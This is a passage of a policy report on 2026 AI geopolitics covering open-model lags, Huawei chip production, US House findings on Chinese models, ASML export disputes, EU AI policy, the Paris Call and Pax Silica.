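Some of the difference comes from comparing a single date with an average over years. The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into the training data. American developers can do this too, so the result suggests that makers of open models either do it more or neglect skills that the private tests cover.

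Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other things. Epoch AI's cyber figure is larger than its general one, which suggests they are. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found the reverse for an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. It rated the model's overall abilities level with an American model from December 2025 and its cyber abilities level with one from February 2026.

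Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model along with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the average lag in general capabilities rising slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so the evidence doesn't show a clear trend.

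| Estimate | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in January 2026 | Chinese and American | General, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
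| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed | General, on one day | 93 days |

### What unreleased models do to the estimates

All these figures use American models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, the real lag in December was six months. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so both companies have models that these comparisons leave out.

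Chinese companies also delay or withhold the weights of some models. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. Alibaba had released most of its Qwen models openly, but it launched Qwen4-Max in November without the weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivaled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The error could therefore go in either direction. It is probably larger on the American side, since American companies have far more compute and have begun withholding some of their strongest models.

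Withholding a model may also slow any followers that rely on distillation, since they can't train on its answers. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) describes two months in the autumn when Chinese companies released only small, fast models. American companies had just strengthened their defenses against distillation, and many people took the lull as a sign that Chinese companies had relied on it. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro rebuts this, because Moonshot improved its model with those defenses in place. That is some evidence, though Moonshot could have collected data before the defenses went up.

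In testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a China specialist, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they could not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine (Chan, 2026). Several of these innovations reduce the computing power a model needs. A "mixture of experts" model, for instance, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text.

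### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range.

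The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies that Huawei's starting output is below 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. Epoch AI gets a similar figure for 2026, about 0.5%, if it counts only the chips that Huawei can equip with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of the disagreement may come from whether to count chips built with foreign or slower memory.

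| Huawei chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these numbers, about a third of Huawei's 2026 output needs foreign memory that it can no longer buy legally. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls them speculative.

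Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on the total. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 a chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for about $20,000. Either Huawei's other models are much cheaper, which is plausible, or it will sell fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

The 880,000 H100 equivalents roughly match all the compute Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025, and are around ten times what the H200 deliveries through October seem to have added. Other Chinese companies also make chips. Chan cites a plan by Cambricon to deliver 500,000 in 2026, and a market estimate that gave domestic suppliers 41% of Chinese sales in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90%. But the world's stock of compute more than triples each year, so a country that only doubles its own falls further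 behind.

The comparison in H100 equivalents probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

The same comparison may understate how well Huawei's chips perform at inference, where memory speed matters more. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes it also has half the price. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in a design due this year, against 72 in an Nvidia rack. Messages between distant chips in such a system pass through shared links, so performance depends on keeping most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

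Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers.

### Memory first, then manufacturing

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls cut off the supply at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. After that, Huawei will have to rely on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which is only beginning to make HBM in large quantities. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

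Smuggling memory chips would help Huawei but still leave it far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. It projects that Nvidia will produce about 100 million in 2028, a figure Nvidia will have exceeded by 2030.

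Chan argues instead that the near-term bottleneck is the capacity to make advanced processors. ASML can't sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. This raises costs and spoils more chips. Chan reports that Chinese factories nevertheless aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years.

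The two accounts are compatible. More memory would let Huawei finish more chips now, but each would still be weak. Epoch AI expects performance per chip to become a larger part of the problem by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

Huawei can partly compensate by making chips bigger, but large chips are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a factory gets 70% usable chips at 137 square millimeters, the size of a Huawei phone processor. At the same rate of defects, the yield for a large AI chip of 800 square millimeters would be

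0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The calculation also shows why Huawei's longer-term plan is hard. The company wants to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. If both layers have to be free of defects, about half the stacked phone chips would work (0.70 × 0.70), but only 1% to 2% of the large chips would. Huawei is starting with phones and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits two years earlier.

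### Why Chinese companies give models away

Publishing a model's weights lets a company short of chips reach users it could not serve itself, because customers who download a model such as Qwen supply their own hardware and electricity. Other developers also improve the model at no cost to its maker. Jin and colleagues found that, at every model size, the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the originals.

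The Chinese government encourages this. At the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping called for open-source development. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for users to leave. But the approach can make commercial sense without a government plan. Meta, an American company with plenty of chips, used it to make its Llama models the standard for open AI before Qwen overtook them.

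Foreign users mostly want cheap models that they can adapt. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that even on Moonshot's own service, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Governments and companies in poorer countries may have few alternatives to downloadable models, small versions of which run on ordinary servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey in which only 30 countries hosted public cloud sites with the processors AI needs, and argues that downloadable models are among the few ways for the rest to run AI under their own control.

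American chip rules barely restrict these users. A company in Brazil or Ohio can run a Chinese model on chips it already owns, and downloading the model involves no shipment for BIS to license. The November rule on remote access doesn't cover such a company either, because that rule restricts only Chinese customers of foreign data centers.

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates, but they found almost no mention of these models in American patents. They suspect that companies use the models and avoid saying so in legal documents. The House investigation supports that suspicion, at least for a few well-known companies.

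Whether this openness lasts depends partly on money. Free downloads bring in no revenue, and the House committees report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Qwen4-Max is closed. Some Chinese companies may be giving their models away only until they have enough users to start charging, a common strategy for challengers. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

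### The House committees' investigation

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American models, and because no American open-weight model matches their price and performance.

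The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

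The chairs compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about cost and delay, but it is imperfect. Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on American machines, and Alibaba can't switch it off. The committees say replacing such models can take months of work, which is a much smaller problem than spending years rebuilding phone networks. They argue more convincingly that a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

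They also worry about misuse and about behavior that ordinary tests miss. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 used published fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can run that model, and the committees say that a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to remove its safeguards. Banning it at Airbnb would not prevent such attacks, because hackers could still run it themselves.

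The claim that much of China's progress depends on material taken from American models is harder to assess. The chairs write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. American agencies and AI companies have described large distillation campaigns, so the practice does occur, but Chan's testimony gives good reason to doubt that it accounts for most of the progress.

The recommendations include building American open models, finding out where Chinese ones are used, sharing information about threats, and penalizing illicit distillation. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicize the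 risks of Chinese ones was already moving through Congress in September.

Amazon released Ergo, now the best American open-weight model, eleven days after the committees published. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further behind than Kimi. Companies that want a downloadable American model now have a stronger option, but on this measure they still give up some quality.

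### Whether the chip controls slowed China

Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite this record. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete, and the production figures support this. But the newsletter Geopolitechs warns that by the time Washington relaxes its rules, Chinese customers may have settled on domestic chips and software and have no reason to return to Nvidia.

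Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term by limiting compute, but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. That seems the most plausible reading, but it is difficult to disprove because it fits both slow progress today and any later success.

No one knows what China would have done without the export controls, so it is hard to tell whether they worked. A gap of three months doesn't show that they failed, since there might otherwise have been no gap at all. We also can't infer from Huawei's weakness that the controls held back Chinese models, because Chinese laboratories have also had smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

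Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that scarcity changed how Chinese developers work. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers made more copies of language-model projects to modify. The weekly increase was 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. Comparing the two groups helps account for the release of ChatGPT, which came weeks after the October 2022 controls and made developers everywhere more interested in language models. But the Chinese government had been promoting open collaboration since 2015, and Chinese interest may have been rising faster anyway.

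A stronger test would compare Chinese companies with each other. If scarcity drives efficiency and openness, the laboratories with the fewest chips should have become the most efficient and open. Alibaba fits this theory poorly. It is one of China's largest AI companies, yet it released more than 100 open-weight models in 2024, when small start-ups had much more reason to economize.

Export controls don't cover most of the machines for hybrid bonding, the process that joins stacked chips, so China can still import them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This suggests that Chinese factories prefer foreign tools when they can get them, and that controls on other tools therefore create customers for Chinese toolmakers. But the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March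 2026, even though no ban on foreign ones had forced it to. Beijing seems to want substitutes with or without controls, though buyers and toolmakers may also be preparing for controls they expect later.

The next two years should provide better evidence, as the stockpile of foreign memory runs out. If Huawei's output stalls near 1 million H100 equivalents, the controls on memory are working about as Epoch AI's model predicts. If it reaches several times that with Chinese memory, the pressure has probably helped build a domestic industry faster than outsiders thought possible. Telling these two cases apart requires a reliable estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't enforce its rules, or learn how buyers evade them, without better information about who is using the chips.

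Knowing which chips trained China's best models would also help in judging the export controls. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If Chinese laboratories can match recent American models using domestic hardware, chip controls have lost much of their power to hold back Chinese models. If the laboratories still depend on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, the gap between Chinese and American models is small mainly because the controls failed to block access to those chips, and the rules of November 2026 could still widen it.

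## Europe between the United States and China

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. To stop ASML from repairing those machines, the United States must persuade the Dutch government or override it, and in 2026 Congress considered a bill to override it. That year European users also lost access to two American AI models overnight, the European Union (EU) postponed the strictest part of its AI law, and its plans for computing power produced many announcements but little funding.

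### What Europe holds and what it lacks

No factory can make leading AI chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Europe's other main asset is its market of about 450 million people. The AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system there, so OpenAI and Alibaba must both follow it or stay out.

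Europe lacks most of the rest of the AI stack. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of Europe's cloud, mainly on Nvidia's chips, and few leading models are European. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025.

Europe would find it hard to use ASML as a threat against the United States. If the Dutch government withheld new machines, American chip supplies would shrink over several years, because factories would keep using the machines they have, whereas Washington can cut off access to an AI model in an evening. The United States could also retaliate against ASML, which builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. China has some leverage over ASML too, since lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets.

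### ASML and the Dutch export license

Under EU law, goods with both civilian and military uses need a license to leave the EU, and each member state issues its own licenses. A member state can also require licenses for other goods for reasons of public security. The Dutch government did this for chipmaking tools, so ASML applies to it for export licenses, and officials decide case by case.

The Dutch government has tightened its export policy in steps. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licenses for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The United States controlled exports of two older DUV models, because they contain American parts, until the Dutch took over that licensing in September 2024. The two governments still disagree about other DUV machines and about repairs.

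The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill, would settle the disagreement in Washington's favor. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. BIS exempted both countries when it extended its controls on foreign-made tools in December 2024, but the bill would make that exemption conditional.

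The servicing ban could do more damage than the sales ban. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by ASML's engineers, so Chinese factories would gradually lose output from machines they already own.

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% this year. At the third quarter's pace, that is worth roughly €9 billion a year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese toolmakers to develop their own machines faster. Opponents of chip controls make the same argument, but it is probably weaker for lithography machines, which are among the hardest tools for China to replace.

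The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" and, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), also cited the economic risk. Ministers had already lobbied in Washington, and by late June they were there for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China.

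Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress was due to take up in December.

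The Dutch position leaves room for a deal. The Dutch government has restricted more of ASML's sales over the years, usually after American requests, and it objects more to Washington making the decision than to the restrictions themselves. The threat of the bill may therefore get Washington part of what it wants even if Congress never passes the bill. European countermeasures are less certain because they would need support from countries that have no company like ASML to protect and could lose substantial exports to the United States.

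### Why the EU delayed its AI law

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first deadline it postponed. It delayed the duties of providers of "high-risk" systems to document them, test them and arrange human oversight. For AI used in decisions such as hiring, credit and border control, these duties now start on December 2, 2027, instead of in August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028, instead of in August 2027.

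There are three common explanations for the delay. The first is American pressure. Vice President Vance criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The second is lobbying by European companies. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus and Mistral, the leading French AI developer, asked for a two-year pause. The third is that the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show that they comply.

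The amendment's content fits the second and third explanations better than the first. It kept the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which weigh most heavily on American companies such as OpenAI and Google. If Washington had dictated the change, it would probably have asked for relief from them. The amendment also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

Late standards were probably the immediate reason the EU postponed the duties. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have started the duties once standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final version fixed the dates, so companies will face the duties even if the standards are late again. But the EU could have let companies comply without standards, and lobbying from both sides of the Atlantic may well have influenced its choice to postpone the duties instead.

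### Money promised and money spent

The EU's largest plan for computing power is its AI gigafactories. On July 30 the Commission invited bids for up to seven. *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* (Telecompaper) reports that over €10 billion of the advertised €30 billion would be public money, including matching funds from member states, and that the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) found that only about €1 billion was committed.

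The full €30 billion is about $34 billion at the exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May. The committed €1 billion is less than 2% of that round.

The Commission's original design gives each gigafactory about 100,000 advanced chips. If all seven used chips like Nvidia's B200, their combined power would be

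700,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

That is 9% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, and a large addition for Europe. But the Commission wants the sites running only by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, 2026). If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year until then, the seven sites would hold about half a percent of it. Newer chips would raise the share but also cost more, and the budget of €4.3 billion (about $4.9 billion) per site looks tight. One hundred thousand H200s with their servers would have cost about $3.8 billion at the earlier unofficial price, leaving around $1.1 billion for the building, power and everything else.

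Some European leaders want a "Euro stack", meaning European control of the main layers from chips to applications. In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), Mark Scott predicted in January that the EU, the United States and China would build increasingly opposed stacks. The gigafactories fall short of a Euro stack because they will run on American chips. They would give Europe control of the buildings and of who uses them, but the November rule on overseas data centers shows that Washington can attach conditions to chips long after allowing their export.

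Several more plans appeared in early December, when President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a technology summit in Paris.

| Plan | Sum | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed in July | Bidding opened in July, sites due by mid-2028 |
| European Future AI lab | Over €1 billion at first | Seven founding states, start expected in the second quarter of 2027 |
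| About 30 projects from 80 companies | Over €3 billion | Presented at the summit |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Not announced at the summit | The Commission is designing it |

The lab is Europe's most direct attempt to build frontier models. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with the Commission, and it will combine public computing power with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the funding and starting date. A billion euros could pay for good research and perhaps a strong specialized model, but it is far too little to keep pace with the leaders, whose costs at the frontier grow two- to threefold or more every year.

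Eight large companies, including ASML, Mistral, Siemens and Airbus, also agreed to work together. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that ASML and Mistral will develop computing capacity in Europe, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centers. The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion to Europe's yearly output by 2030–2035, but none has been built yet, so the estimate should carry little weight for now.

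### What the June cutoff cost

The American order of June 12 was a small test of Europe's dependence on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses were interrupted mid-task when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that their contracts usually gave them no remedy. But the immediate economic damage was probably slight. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. They could still use older American models, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks.

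Europeans learned something from the June shutdown about how a larger one might happen. Washington gave no notice, published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Losing every American model, or the cloud services they run on, would be far more serious, and the damage can't be estimated from the June shutdown.

The obvious fallback is a downloadable Chinese model. British and American government testers compared one, Kimi K3, with leading American models in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 tasks of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, but the best American models did so on about 20. The testers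 had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Still, a European defender relying on Kimi K3 would have had a noticeably weaker tool for finding security flaws in its own systems.

Since Macron's warning about relying on American models, European leaders have mostly called for more capacity. At the December summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest". The order probably helped the case for the new lab, but it did not prompt the gigafactories, which the Commission had announced more than a year earlier.

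### The Paris Call

On November 9 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), published on December 2, is a separate appeal about industrial competitiveness.

The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on November 10, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Only three of the nine governments belong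 to the EU. Germany, Italy and Poland, which helped found the new lab three weeks later, are on neither list.

The signers made three sets of promises:

- **Evaluation.** They will develop a common way to test frontier models and manage their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build in ways to shut models down.
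- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown promise is the most substantial, because it also covers models in training and models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders can rarely see. The promise on warnings is much looser, because the signers agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to set one up.

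The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). China's absence especially weakens the clause in which developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from downloadable models, because the strongest such models come from Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies that did not sign.

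The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration is too weak. It contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a developer could find in testing that a model is dangerous and still release it without violating any threshold in the declaration. The published versions also differ. In the Canadian version, the signers call for urgent results on "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification". The Canadian text may be an earlier draft, and no version explains who would verify what.

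A defender of the declaration could reply that firmer limits would have driven away the companies that did sign. Standard formats for test results are also useful without limits, since governments can't agree on a threshold until they measure the same thing. France had not joined an earlier appeal, on September 21, in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later it produced a declaration with detailed promises from companies but support from fewer governments.

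### Alignment, autonomy or mediation

The case for **alignment with Washington** is stronger than Dutch ministers' speeches suggest. Europe depends most urgently on American chips, cloud services and models, and Washington badly wants tighter limits on servicing ASML's machines in China. The Netherlands could accept those limits in return for a written guarantee that European governments and infrastructure operators would keep access to American models. ASML can better afford this than it could a year ago, because China's share of its sales has fallen while total demand has grown. The Netherlands also joined an American-led chip pact in June, so cooperation has not broken down. But the guarantee might not hold, because American chip policy toward China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026, and the June order made no exception for allies.

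Autonomy is most sensible as a limited goal. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no state can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but that running models on their own hardware is feasible. On that view, a gigafactory would be worth having even if it never trained a leading model, because hospitals and ministries could use it to run Mistral's models or downloaded ones during a cutoff. The facility would still need American chips, but neither Washington nor Beijing could easily disable chips or downloaded models already in Europe. The models would fall behind as newer ones came out. Like the Galileo satellites, the gigafactory would be a kind of insurance, and the case for it depends on the price.

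**Mediation** relies on Europe's rule-making power. Under the AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models, American and Chinese companies included, must assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the Commission if they offer them in the EU. Few other authorities have a legal right to safety information from companies in both countries, and the Paris Call offers a standard format for publishing some of it. European governments could use this position to propose tests that neither rival would accept from the other. But American and Chinese companies can keep their strongest models out of Europe, and in September Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss AI without European participation.

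## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

Most countries have neither a company like ASML nor a market of 450 million people to bargain with. In 2026 they could join Pax Silica, a Washington-led coalition on AI supply chains, or the Beijing-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They could also take part in a United Nations (UN) dialogue open to every member state. Countries can join more than one of these, and a few are in all three.

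### Pax Silica's first year

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The members want secure supplies of what advanced AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. In practice this mostly means depending less on China, especially for refined rare earths.

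Many of the later members have something the supply chain needs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January, have cheap energy and money to invest. The Philippines has nickel, and Panama has the canal. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most leading AI chips, has not signed, probably because most of the members do not recognize it as a state. It attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

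### Who signed the San Francisco Declaration

On November 15 the United States and nine other countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a "Founders Retreat" convened by Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica. The State Department listed the other signatories as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the United Kingdom, though some reports gave only eight. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) give the same nine names.

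Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission are not on the list, and had signed only the original declaration. Sweden signed in March. Germany and the Netherlands were among the new signatories announced at a June summit, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), and the Commission signed for the EU that month (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). The Netherlands had taken part in the December launch without signing, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis from a Spanish think tank, counts it among the founders.

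No EU country signed in San Francisco, but the retreat may just have been for the earliest members, since the ten signers are the seven countries from the launch and the first three to join afterwards. That is a simpler explanation than the quarrel over ASML, though the Dutch government would still have had a reason to hesitate. The signers call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology, and Washington could have quoted that in the argument over servicing ASML's machines in China.

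### What the signers agreed to

The San Francisco signers agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The technology includes know-how and manufacturing capacity as well as goods and software. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate shipping. The text does not mention China, but it refers to economic coercion and "non-market" practices, which are usual US complaints about China.

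The signers also proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

None of this is legally binding. The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and each government will decide later what to do. In January the Elcano Royal Institute described the original declaration as principles "still without an implementation mechanism". The working groups could become that mechanism, but so far they have only been proposed.

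The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be only $10 million per signatory. At the unofficial price given earlier, $250 million would buy about 6,600 H200s with their servers, while the EU wants about 100,000 chips in each of its gigafactories.

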